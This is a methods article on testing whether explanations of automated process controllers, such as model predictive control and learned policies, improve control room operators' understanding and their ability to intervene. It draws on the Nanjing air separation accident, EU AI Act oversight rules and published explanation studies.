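# Measuring whether explanations improve industrial control operators' knowledge and their ability to intervene in automated plant decisions

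## What plant operators oversee and what explanations are meant to change

Industrial control operators monitor and run power stations, refineries, paper mills and chemical plants, usually from a control room. Automated controllers now do much of the minute-to-minute work. Some select actions by forecasting how the plant will respond, others by applying a strategy learned from data. The operator's job is then to watch the controller and overrule it when it errs. Explanations, meaning information about what the controller is doing, why, or what it predicts will happen next, should make that job easier.

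Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help, and this is harder to test than it looks because an operator can understand a controller well and still stop it too late. Few researchers have tested an AI controller's explanations on working operators. Most of the evidence comes from studies of decision aids and of displays for older kinds of automation.

### Inside the control room

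A control room gathers readings of temperature, pressure, flow, level and product purity from sensors all over the plant. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), written largely at the research centres of the automation company ABB, describes plants with several hundred such signals, which operators follow across several screens. When a signal crosses a preset limit, an alarm sounds.

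The simplest controller is the control loop, which compares one measurement with a target and moves one valve or motor to close the gap. Switching the loop from automatic to manual mode lets the operator move the valve or motor instead. Loops interfere with one another because a change in one part of a plant spreads to the others.

An air separation plant, for example, cools air to between −170 and −190 °C and separates oxygen, nitrogen and argon by their boiling points, in columns that exchange material and heat. At one such plant, which supplies a steel company in Nanjing, China, a typical task is to raise oxygen output by 5% within 20 minutes. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reports from the control system's logs that an operator who does this by hand typically takes 80 to 100 separate actions, or one every 12 to 15 seconds.

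The plant therefore hands load changes to model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly forecasts the plant with a mathematical model and picks the moves that best meet the targets within limits. In the version that Yang and colleagues built for training operators at this plant, an upper layer first chooses economic targets, chiefly to save electricity. A lower layer then draws a path for each variable from its present reading to its target:

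r(t + s) = y(t) + (y* − y(t)) · (1 − e^(−s/τ))

Here y(t) is the current reading, y* the target, s the time ahead, and τ the time constant, which is the time the path takes to cover about 63% of the gap. The controller looks for the sequence of moves whose forecast stays closest to all these paths, with penalties for breaking limits, for large moves and for straying from the economic targets. It carries out only the first move, then takes new readings and starts again. The plan is calculated from y(t), so a false reading distorts all of it. Because each move is a compromise among many variables, an operator who sees a valve open can rarely point to a single reason.

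Learned controllers are even harder to follow. They replace the forecast and the search with a function fitted to data or through trial and error in a simulator, so there may be no forecast to inspect. In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues expected machine learning mostly to recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. In that case, the operator overrides the system by declining its advice.

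Plants also respond slowly. If a variable has a first-order response with a time constant of 30 minutes, then ten minutes after a wrong step it has made only 28% of its eventual change. While an operator waits for clear evidence of an error, most of its effect is still to come, and the correction will take just as long to show.

### Why reliable automation weakens supervision

When an automated controller seldom errs, its supervisor has little reason to watch it and little chance to practise intervening. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) discusses this "automation conundrum", citing the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. As automation becomes more reliable, people pay less attention to it and become worse at stepping in when it fails. Engineers also call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

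Morrow and Hughes Green, psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, write in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026) that manual skills also fade when operators rarely use them. They describe long quiet stretches that end in a sudden spike of work, a pattern they see in today's plants and expect to be stronger in advanced reactors. They also warn of mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about what the automation is currently set to do. As Kotriwala and colleagues point out, plants run with a high level of autonomy in steady production but offer very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, so operators tend to take over when the plant is most difficult to run.

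How far the evidence applies to process plants is uncertain. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed twelve articles, many of them about cars, ships and robots. They report that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. A refinery operator usually has more time than a driver but has far more to piece together, so the 27-second figure is of little use in a control room, though the mechanism behind it probably applies there too.

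Operators also sometimes fail in the opposite way, losing confidence in MPC and switching it off, which Kotriwala and colleagues describe as a known problem in the industry. An explanation that only made operators more suspicious would lead them to override the controller more often, including when it was right. It has to help them tell when the controller is right and when it is wrong.

### The accident at the Nanjing gas plant

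Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a model predictive controller failed and then its supervisors did too. An instrumentation engineer at the Nanjing plant recalibrated a feedback measurement that the controller weighted heavily, and left it reading 2.5641% below the true value. During an automated load change, the controller acted on the false reading and drove the plant towards nitrogen blockage, a fault in which nitrogen gets into the argon columns and stalls them.

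The plant tracks this danger with an indicator. An alarm goes off when the indicator falls below 97%, and the plant must stop production immediately if it falls below 92%. The operators left MPC running until the 97% alarm, then switched it off and took over by hand. Yang and colleagues judged the manual recovery slow and inefficient, and the indicator kept falling, past 92%. Over the roughly six hours the accident lasted, the plant discharged a large amount of argon, and its oxygen fell so far short of the required purity that steel production downstream was badly affected.

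The operators failed in three ways. They did not understand the controller's odd moves early in the error. They intervened late, because of an alarm rather than anything they had noticed about the controller. After taking control, they handled the recovery badly. A good explanation might have helped them understand the moves and therefore intervene sooner. It would have done little for the recovery, which depends mostly on practice. Yang and colleagues responded with a training simulator that introduces deliberate controller errors for operators to catch.

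The record of the first failure is not conclusive. Yang and colleagues infer that the operators did not understand the controller, but their evidence is a plot of the indicator and of who held control at each moment. The plot shows exactly when the takeover happened, but not what the operators believed. They may have noticed the strange moves and decided to wait, trusted a controller that had performed well most of the time, or known about the recalibration and thought it unimportant. Any of these would produce the same plot. Only a test of what the operators knew, taken before the alarm, could distinguish between these possibilities.

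An explanation would not necessarily have helped. A message that MPC was correcting a low reading would have described the controller accurately but the plant wrongly, because it would have relied on the same bad measurement. The operators needed some indication of how heavily the decision depended on that one instrument. Anyone who knew of the recalibration, or who could check a second instrument, would then have had reason for doubt.

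### From explanation to plant outcome

Several steps must succeed before the words or graphics on a screen can help keep a plant within its limits. The table lists them in order.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can still fail when the link before it held |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The display gives correct, relevant information about the controller | (first link) |
| Knowledge | The operator takes the information in and can use it to predict what the controller will do | The explanation takes longer to read than the situation allows |
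| Detection | The operator notices that the controller is wrong now | The operator is busy with another screen |
| Decision | The operator judges that an override is better than waiting | The controller has always been right before |
| Action | The operator makes the right intervention, correctly and in time | Manual skill has faded |
| Plant outcome | The plant stays within its limits or returns to them | The process responds too slowly for the correction to take hold |

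The effect of an explanation shrinks at each link between understanding and a good outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation raises the share of operators who understand the controller from 50% to 80%, that each of the four later links holds for 80% of those who reach it, and that nobody succeeds without understanding. Good outcomes then rise from about 20% to about 33%. Knowledge improves by 30 points but outcomes improve by only about 12, a gain that an experiment with a few dozen operators could easily miss.

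Real cases can differ from this calculation in either direction. An explanation can improve one link and weaken the next. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which greater transparency seemed to make people less able to notice and correct a model's sizable mistakes, apparently because it overloaded them with information. In 2021, they knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation, so the link from explanation to knowledge was largely untested under time pressure.

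Operators can also intervene without understanding the automated decision. At Nanjing, an alarm was enough for operators to switch off the controller, whether or not anyone had understood it. A correct override is therefore weak evidence of understanding, just as a high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that someone will override correctly. Saghafian and colleagues similarly distinguish "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the system, from "causal power", meaning the ability to intervene, and write that an overseer needs both. Transparency in the interface provides epistemic access at best.

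### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers much of the same chain. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) restates these demands as abilities that oversight staff should have, which is useful to experimenters because they can test abilities.

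The Article sets no pass mark. American nuclear licensing is more demanding. Morrow and Hughes Green describe a validation stage in which applicants demonstrate, in realistic scenarios, that operators can perform effectively. The stop button is also poorly suited to a continuous process. At Nanjing, switching off MPC stopped its wrong moves, but the plant was still running and disturbed, and its condition then worsened under manual control.

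Many process controllers probably fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The other covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The relevant entry for plants is safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which does not cover refineries, paper mills or chemical works as such. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the company using the system must also be an officially designated "critical entity". An AI pressure sensor in a water system would count, but a tool that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid would not.

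The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. MPC is hard to classify under this rule because its purpose is often economic but its errors can have physical effects. It is also debatable whether conventional MPC is an "AI system". The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), depends on whether a system "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, which a learned policy clearly does.

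None of these duties applies yet. As of December 2026, they are set to apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, postponed from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028. AI in machinery is handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk systems in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private power company that installed a controller in 2025 and never substantially redesigns it may therefore never have any duty to its operators under Article 14.

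## Specifying and checking the explanation to be tested

The explanation is the treatment in the experiment, so another team should be able to reproduce it from the published description. "Operators saw the controller's reasons" could mean a single line of text or a page of graphs. A usable description gives the exact words or graphics, the calculation behind them, when they appear, how often they change and what the operator has to click to see them. If software generates new text each time, the experimenters also need to keep every message each operator received.

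### One valve movement, seven explanations

In an invented example, a controller closes the feed valve of a distillation column from 60% open to 56%. The pressure drop across the column is 37 mbar, and the limit is 40 mbar. An analyser upstream has detected lighter feed, which will boil into more vapour and raise the pressure drop. Each row in the table gives an accurate explanation of this valve movement, although the rows on input contributions and changed inputs are written as if a learned controller made it.

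| Type of explanation | What the operator might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action and goal | Feed valve 60% → 56%, to keep pressure drop below 40 mbar | Why the controller acts at 37 mbar |
| Active limit | The pressure-drop limit is holding back the feed | When the column would reach the limit |
| Forecast | Two curves: a peak of 40 mbar with the cut, 42 without it | How far to trust the readings behind the curves |
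| Contribution of each input | Pressure drop −2.0, feed composition −1.5, steam flow +0.5 | What would happen without the cut |
| Outcome of another action | At 60% open, pressure drop passes 40 mbar in 18 minutes | Which reading prompted the cut |
| Input that would change the action | At 35 mbar, the valve would have stayed at 60% | Whether the cut was needed |
| Language-model answer | The controller is easing back the feed to stop the column flooding as lighter material arrives | Which parts the software calculated and which it inferred |

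Only the curves showed that the limit was 18 minutes away, and only the input contributions showed that the upstream analyser had prompted the move. A knowledge test on the 18 minutes would make the input contributions look useless, so the experimenters have to decide what operators should be able to do before choosing the content of the explanation.

### Levels of transparency

The best-known scheme for sorting this content is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it for military robots and software agents in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those projections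 are.

Chen and colleagues base their structure on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive a situation, understand it and then predict what will happen next. Endsley's levels build on one another, but they treat their own as separable, so someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also expect transparency to lower trust in an unreliable agent, so a fall in trust does not mean that an explanation has failed.

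The levels fit MPC badly. In the column example, the controller cuts the feed because it forecasts 42 mbar. That forecast is both a reason (level 2) and a projection (level 3), so two careful designers could classify it differently. Uncertainty is also hard to place, because the model attaches it to projections, but the doubt that mattered at the Nanjing gas plant was about a present measurement.

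Designers have disagreed about what belongs at each level of the SAT model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed efforts to validate the model. They found interfaces that put the content of one level at another, or repeated it at several. Even interfaces from the laboratory that devised the model differed from one another. They judged it premature to call the model verified, meaning that designers can apply it consistently, or validated, meaning that it predicts how people perform. Another team therefore can't work out what to build from a statement that operators received "level 2 transparency".

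The word "transparency" needs care because it has two meanings, which Skraaning and colleagues call "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency. Seeing-into transparency, the sense used in human factors research, means that users can see how the automation works. Seeing-through transparency, the sense used in fields such as teleoperation and network design, means that the technology works so smoothly that users don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues' example of seeing-through design is MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

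### Explaining model predictive control

An MPC system solves an explicit optimisation problem, so software can calculate reasons from the solution, but presenting them has been harder. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed operators' work and found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not help them monitor, diagnose and adjust MPC. They designed a replacement display that draws the data so that the important relationships are visible, an approach called representation aiding. In some MPC systems, an upper layer called the linear program (LP) chooses economic targets. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, describe plant staff still searching large static tables to find out "why is the LP cutting feed rate?"

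Siang and O'Connor answer the question with shadow prices. A shadow price is the change in the controller's economic objective if a limit moves by one unit. They split each price into contributions from the variables that the controller is still free to adjust:

λⱼ = c₁h₁ⱼ + c₂h₂ⱼ + … + cₖhₖⱼ

Here λⱼ is the shadow price of limit j, and cᵢ is the cost of moving adjustable variable i by one unit. The term hᵢⱼ is how far variable i must move to shift limited variable j by one unit while the other active limits hold. In the worked example, a shadow price of −56.22 is the sum of about −81.37 from one variable and +25.14 from another, so the first variable is mainly responsible for that limit. An assignment algorithm then pairs each active limit with one adjustable variable. For the column, it would pair the pressure drop with the feed valve.

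Siang and O'Connor acknowledge that these pairings have no agreed ground truth. They also show that a pairing can change when costs change, even if the controller's chosen targets stay the same. The operator would then see a different explanation for the same behaviour. An experiment with this method has to hold the costs fixed, or at least record them.

A pairing also leaves out time, although a predictive controller often acts because of what it expects to happen later. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) compares two explanations of a greenhouse controller that turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME, a general method that attributes an output to its current inputs, gives the low indoor and outdoor temperatures as the cause. The paper's method adds that the greenhouse would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its 18 °C minimum. Both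 explanations are true, but only the second would let an operator check the decision against a weather forecast.

Their software checks possible reasons in a fixed order: an active safety limit, the lack of a feasible cheaper option, a future violation to prevent, an economic gain, and a match with past patterns. It stops at the first reason that the evidence supports, then uses a language model to write the text. If the 4% feed cut both protected the column and saved money, the headline reason would be safety. That is sensible for a display, but it would mislead an operator who took safety as the complete reason.

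### Explaining learned controllers

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on controllers trained by trial and error and finds no agreed way to classify explanations of these controllers. Some methods explain a controller's whole strategy, while others explain a sequence of actions or a single action. Some strategies, such as small decision trees, can be read directly, and the rest need an explanation produced afterwards.

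SHAP, a widely used method of this second kind, divides a controller's output among its inputs. The contributions add up to the difference between the present output and an average output over a set of reference states:

present output = average output + sum of contributions

Suppose the average valve position in the column example is 59%. The SHAP contributions in the table (−2.0, −1.5 and +0.5) add up to −3, which is the difference between that average and the present output of 56%. The operator, however, wants to know about the four-point cut from 60%. The SHAP values don't explain that cut, and they would change with a different set of reference states even if the controller stayed the same.

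Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied SHAP to a learned controller for factory air compressors, using 1,024 randomly sampled states as the reference. They explained the summed output of all the compressors, so their figures cannot explain why a particular compressor started. They also measured how strongly the output reacted to small changes in each input. Both methods mostly ranked pressure and forecast demand as the most important inputs. In one three-compressor set-up, though, SHAP ranked the present level of one compressor above the next demand forecast, while the sensitivity measure reversed that order. Experimenters who showed operators only one of these rankings would have to justify the choice.

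"Counterfactual" also needs a definition, because researchers use the word in two ways. Saulières uses it for the change in the inputs that would have produced a different action. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. The table has a row for each meaning.

TalkToAgent is a set of five language-model programs that answer typed questions about a learned controller. It was tested on a simulation of four connected water tanks. One program sends each question to a suitable tool. The tools calculate each input's contribution (using a version of SHAP), expected rewards over time, or the results of an alternative action. Another program turns the resulting graph into a short explanation. If the user proposes a new control strategy, a third program writes code for it, a fourth checks that the code matches the request,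 and a fifth helps fix errors.

Users can also ask for a "more conservative" controller, and the software turns that phrase into a number, α. With α = 0.3, each alternative action moves only 30% of the way from the previous alternative action towards the one the real controller took. Slightly different wording from two operators could produce different values of α, so the experimenters have to log the number as well as the text. The best model picked the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions, so it answered about two with the wrong kind of analysis. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations' quality themselves and did not test any operators.

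The writing program had a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate its answers to that description. This makes the text more useful, but it also lets general process knowledge mix with what the tools calculated. In the column example, "to stop the column flooding" is good chemical engineering, but the controller may contain nothing that represents flooding.

### Testing faithfulness to the controller

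An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the controller's output. The most direct test is to change the supposed cause and run the controller again. For the column, the experimenters could raise the pressure-drop limit from 40 to 43 mbar. If MPC still cuts the valve to 56%, the limit was not the reason. Naagarajan and colleagues include a similar check in their method by solving the control problem again under altered conditions.

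For learned systems, researchers often use a deletion test. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, trained a network to diagnose 15 abnormal events in a simulated nuclear plant from 391 readings. They then took up to ten of the readings that an explanation method ranked as most important and replaced them with their normal operating values. If the ranking is faithful, the diagnosis should get worse quickly. Their preferred method scored 9.38, against 9.60 and 9.96 for two alternatives, on a scale where about 10 would mean the deletions did not affect the diagnosis. It was the most faithful of the three, but the network still diagnosed most events correctly without its top-ranked readings.

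The display then differed from those rankings. For a leaking steam generator tube, the method listed the essential service water system among the three main causes of the network's diagnosis. Shin and colleagues filtered it out because it did not fit the physical flow that operators would recognise, and the pressuriser appeared in the final three instead. The filtered list is easier to follow, but it omits the network's odd dependence on the service water system, which could have alerted an operator to a problem with the network. The deletion test also used the rankings from before filtering, so it did not show whether the explanation operators would see was faithful, and experimenters should test the finished display.

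After only five rounds of training, the SHAP ranking for Bezold and colleagues' controller placed one compressor's level above pressure. They regard such a ranking as uninformative because the controller had not yet learned sensible behaviour. But for an operator, an accurate sign that a controller depends on the wrong input may be the most valuable explanation. Physical plausibility is a poor substitute for faithfulness, because judging explanations by plausibility favours those that make a bad controller look sensible.

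A published "faithfulness" score is not always evidence that an explanation matches the controller's behavior. Naagarajan and colleagues use the term for how closely a text reproduces the information supplied to its writer. On the greenhouse, a simpler baseline scored 1.00 and their own method 0.312, partly because a text about the future goes beyond current readings. They also measured accuracy by comparing explanations with ones that people wrote, and their method scored 0.478 against 0.311 for LIME. Experts who rated the explanations' accuracy agreed only weakly with one another. Checking an explanation against the controller's behavior still requires running the controller again.

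### When a sensor fails

Suppose the pressure-drop transmitter in the example reads 3 mbar too high. The true value is 34 mbar and would peak at 39 mbar without a feed cut, which is inside the limit, but the controller cuts the feed anyway. An explanation that accurately describes the controller would then misdescribe the plant, as with the false reading at Nanjing, so every explanation in the table could still pass a faithfulness test.

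Before any operator takes part, the experimenters should run every planted fault (a controller error they introduce at a known time) through the explanation software and record the text it displays. The text may be worded as confidently as before, or it may change in a way that reveals the fault. Both are legitimate to test, but the experimenters cannot interpret the results unless they know which one operators saw.

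A display can also help operators to doubt a reading. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends putting current data next to past values and earlier expectations, so that people can see how well projections have matched reality. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a decision aid that diagnoses abnormal events, checks the instruments themselves, and leaves the response to the operator. It displays the instrument checks only when it detects a fault. This saves space, but if the software misses a bad sensor, the blank area looks the same as it would with healthy instruments.

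### Delivery and reading

A correct explanation can still arrive too late. Siang and O'Connor analysed an industrial controller at one-minute intervals, and the active limits can change from one interval to the next. If software takes 40 seconds to write an explanation and the operator takes 25 seconds to read it, the controller will have made another decision before the operator finishes. The greenhouse controller works in 15-minute steps, so the same delay would hardly matter.

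Experimenters should measure the time from the controller's move until the full explanation appears, including during upsets, when many variables change at once. Each explanation also needs a timestamp that links it to a particular move. Preparing the explanations in advance makes the experiment easier to control, but they should then appear after a realistic delay so that the study doesn't test a faster system than the plant could have.

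Operators may not read all of the explanation available to them. Cho and Lee's module always displays the leading diagnosis and whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. Operators must select items to see rival diagnoses with confidence levels, trends, or the variables behind the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. Two operators using the same module could therefore see quite different explanations. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the module with operators.

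A log of selections and opening times would record what was on the screen. Eye tracking would show whether the operator looked at it, though a person can look at a sentence without taking it in. A short question after the scenario, such as which limit the display named, gives some evidence of reading. Asking it during the scenario would send operators back to the display and alter the behaviour under study. Operators who ignored the explanation should stay in the main comparison, since being ignored is one way an explanation can fail in a control room.

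### How a false explanation corrupts the results

Suppose the language model's answer about flooding is false, and the controller cut the feed because someone had entered the wrong feed price. The answer is still clear and fits what operators know about columns, so many would believe it and leave the cut in place.

If the experimenters mark a knowledge test against the explanation's text, operators who believed the false sentence get full marks, and the experimenters report better understanding. If they mark it against the controller's real behaviour, the same operators do badly, and the experimenters may conclude that explanations don't help people learn. Ratings of clarity or satisfaction would not expose the problem, because the sentence is clear.

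Measurements of override decisions can also mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that operators make the right decision in 60% of cases without explanations, 75% with faithful explanations, and 20% with false ones. If a fifth of the explanations are false, the average is 64%. The experimenters would report a gain of four percentage points and might call the explanation nearly useless, even though most of the explanations helped operators and the rest were dangerous.

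False explanations are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the trials, because sensor faults and unfamiliar plant states can disrupt the controller and the explanation software together. The errors may therefore cluster in cases where an override is needed. To account for this, experimenters can check each explanation against the controller in advance and report results for faithful and false explanations separately. They can also deliberately include some false explanations to test whether operators notice.

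## Testing what operators know about the controller

Once experimenters know that an explanation is faithful, they need a comprehension test to find out whether operators learn from it. The test scores what operators know, not how well they feel they understand. Experimenters get the correct answers by running the controller or a simulation of the plant, not from the explanation's text.

### Knowledge of the plant, the rules and the limits

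Knowledge of the plant is an understanding of how the process behaves, whether a person or the controller is operating it. An operator who also knows the controller's rules can predict its actions, and one who knows its limits can tell when those actions will be wrong. Most experienced operators know the plant well before they see any explanation but may know almost nothing about the controller's limits, so a single score for all three kinds of knowledge would not show what the explanation changed.

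The table gives one question of each kind about the distillation column described earlier, where the controller cut the feed valve from 60% to 56% because lighter feed was coming.

| Knowledge of | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | The valve stays at 60% as the lighter feed arrives. What happens to the pressure drop? | It rises and passes 40 mbar after about 18 minutes |
| The controller's rules | The same feed arrives, but the pressure drop is 35 mbar. Where does the controller put the valve? | It leaves the valve at 60% |
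| The controller's limits | The transmitter shows 37 mbar but reads 3 mbar too high. What does the controller do, and is it right? | It cuts the feed, needlessly, because the true value would have peaked at 39 mbar |

The question about limits should carry two marks, one for knowing the controller's rule and one for knowing the rule's limit. An operator who answers only that the controller cuts the feed earns the first mark, and must also recognise that the cut is unnecessary to earn the second.

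Questions about the plant are worth asking even if the explanation covers only the controller. If plant scores rise as much as controller scores, operators may just have got better at taking the test. Plant scores also help identify operators who could be predicting the controller's actions from process knowledge alone.

Questions that test whether operators know the controller's limits must include cases where the controller is right. Suppose it errs in five of ten cases. An operator who distrusts it and always answers "wrong" will catch all five errors but also mark all five correct actions wrong. An operator who knows its limits might catch four errors and mark one correct action wrong. Reporting both the errors caught and the correct actions marked wrong helps distinguish knowledge of the limits from general distrust, which would raise both figures.

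### Forward simulation

The standard test of whether operators know the controller's rules is forward simulation, in which a person predicts a system's output from its inputs and an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a careful version with 32 undergraduates, who predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tables of personal data to classify whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

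Each participant studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases because many explanations reveal the network's output. LIME, for instance, displays the predicted output along with the reasons for it. The valve example has the same problem because "Feed valve 60% → 56%" shows where the valve will go.

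Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference to participants' accuracy. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. These figures combine forward simulation with a test in which participants predicted the output for an altered case. On the altered cases alone, a method that showed a similar past example raised accuracy by about 10 points. But Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so about one would have passed the usual significance threshold by chance even if none of the methods worked. They credit any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but by then participants had also studied the examples twice and practised the test. A comparison group that studied the examples again without explanations would show how much of the gain came from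 practice.

Hase and Bansal took the examples away during the forward predictions, and some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. In *ReShap* (2026), a study of software agents that play Atari games, participants can see a readable version of the agent's strategy while they work out its next action. Both arrangements make sense for a control room. Testing with the explanation visible measures whether operators can use it, while testing without it measures what they have learned, which matters if the controller does something unusual while they are looking at another screen.

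A controller usually outputs a number, so the experimenters should ask operators for the direction and size of the move and decide in advance how close an answer must be to count as correct. They should also test operators on an equal mix of rises, falls and pauses. If the controller leaves the valve alone in 14 of 20 intervals, an operator who always answers "no change" scores 70%, compared with about 33% on an equal mix.

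### The Swedish mining and pulp study

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried forward simulation with 14 control room operators in Sweden, eight from copper mining and six from paper pulp production. The decision aid they tested was a neural network that forecast the process but did not control it. At the mine it forecast copper recovery in flotation, which separates the mineral from crushed ore. At the pulp mill it forecast Kappa, a measure of how far the pulping has gone.

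The dashboard had four views. One plotted the forecast, and another showed how accurate past forecasts had been. A matrix showed how much weight the network gave each sensor, and the last view plotted the sensors' histories and marked the moments that had influenced the network most. For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room, each with one operator and two facilitators. The operators described each view aloud before anyone explained it, which exposed misunderstandings that an introduction could have hidden.

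For the forward simulation, the facilitators covered a new forecast with a piece of paper but left the explanations visible. The operator pointed on the paper to where the forecast would be and said how many units it would rise or fall.

Only 2 of 7 pulp operators and 2 of 6 mining operators used the explanations to make their prediction. The rest used the sensors they rely on every day to predict where the process was heading. The four who used the explanations had seemed to understand them better earlier in the session. These group sizes do not match the six pulp and eight mining operators listed elsewhere in the paper, so the share who used the explanations is best read as roughly three in ten.

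Brorsson and colleagues suggest that the others either knew too little about AI or found the task too much like their normal work. With the forecast covered, they faced the same question as on every shift and answered it in the usual way. The dashboard also lacked some of the sensors that the mining operators normally use. All eight had trouble finding the information they wanted, but the reason became clear only after a series of follow-up questions.

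The study describes how operators made their predictions but gives no accuracy scores. Scores would have been hard to interpret anyway, because an operator who predicts the process well can appear to understand the model even if they don't.

### Why the mix of right and wrong forecasts matters

Suppose each forecast is either "up" or "down", and the model is right on 16 of 20. An operator who ignores the model and always predicts the process correctly will match its forecasts on those 16 and score 80%. If the experimenters instead choose ten forecasts that were right and ten that were wrong, the same operator scores 50%, the same as guessing.

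The expected score of anyone who ignores the model is

s = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a)

where p is the share of forecasts that are right and a is the share of cases in which the operator predicts the process correctly. The formula assumes that the operator is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong. When p is 0.5, s is always 0.5, however good the operator is.

| Operator | Score with 16 right, 4 wrong | Score with 10 right, 10 wrong |
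|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model, always right about the process | 80% | 50% |
| Ignores the model, right about the process 75% of the time | 65% | 50% |
| Understands the model well enough to predict it 75% of the time | 75% | 75% |

On the first set, the best process expert scores higher than the only operator who understands the model. An experimenter could therefore hire skilled operators, record an average of 80% and report that the explanations worked, even if they hadn't.

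Brorsson and colleagues recommend a balanced set for future tests, following Hase and Bansal, who also balanced the outputs so that nobody could do well by always giving the same answer. A set of 20 forecasts would have five for each combination of forecast direction and actual direction. The experimenters should then report the scores for right and wrong forecasts separately. This makes it easy to recognise an expert who ignores the model, because they score 100% on the right forecasts and 0% on the wrong ones.

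In a balanced test, operators see a model that is wrong half the time and may trust it less afterwards. It is best to warn them, as Hase and Bansal did, and to run the test after any override trials. Twenty questions are also too few to judge one person's knowledge reliably. Someone who guesses on every question has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right, and about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more.

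A good controller often does what an experienced operator would do, so operators can predict many of its actions by imagining what they would do themselves, without knowing how the controller works. To prevent this, experimenters can ask several operators outside the study what they would do in each case, then choose the test cases so that the controller does something different in half of them.

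### "What would it do if" questions

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one case with the system's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of language models' explanations, still uses this definition, which it traces to Hase and Bansal among others. For the column, the question might be where the controller would set the valve if the pressure-drop limit were 43 mbar instead of 40. The valve would stay at 60%, because the pressure drop is forecast to peak at 42 mbar without a cut.

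An operator could easily answer that question from the forecast curves, but one who knew only that the pressure-drop limit was holding back the feed would have to guess. The same problem arose with one of Hase and Bansal's film reviews. The review described "a bittersweet film", and one method explained its positive classification by the word "bittersweet" alone. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Because the explanation did not cover reviews without "bittersweet", participants could not tell from it whether the classification would change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

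Experimenters should write the questions before they choose the explanation, and try the questions on people who have not seen it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures accuracy with and without explanations, and notes that the difference can be close to zero because people were already doing well without them. The difference can also be negative when an explanation misleads people.

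The altered cases should be physically possible. Hase and Bansal admit that their altered reviews contained word choices that no real reviewer would make. In a plant, a change in feed composition also changes temperatures and flows, so editing one reading can create a situation that could never occur. Running the change through a plant simulator avoids this. A broken sensor is the exception, because it can change one reading while everything else stays the same.

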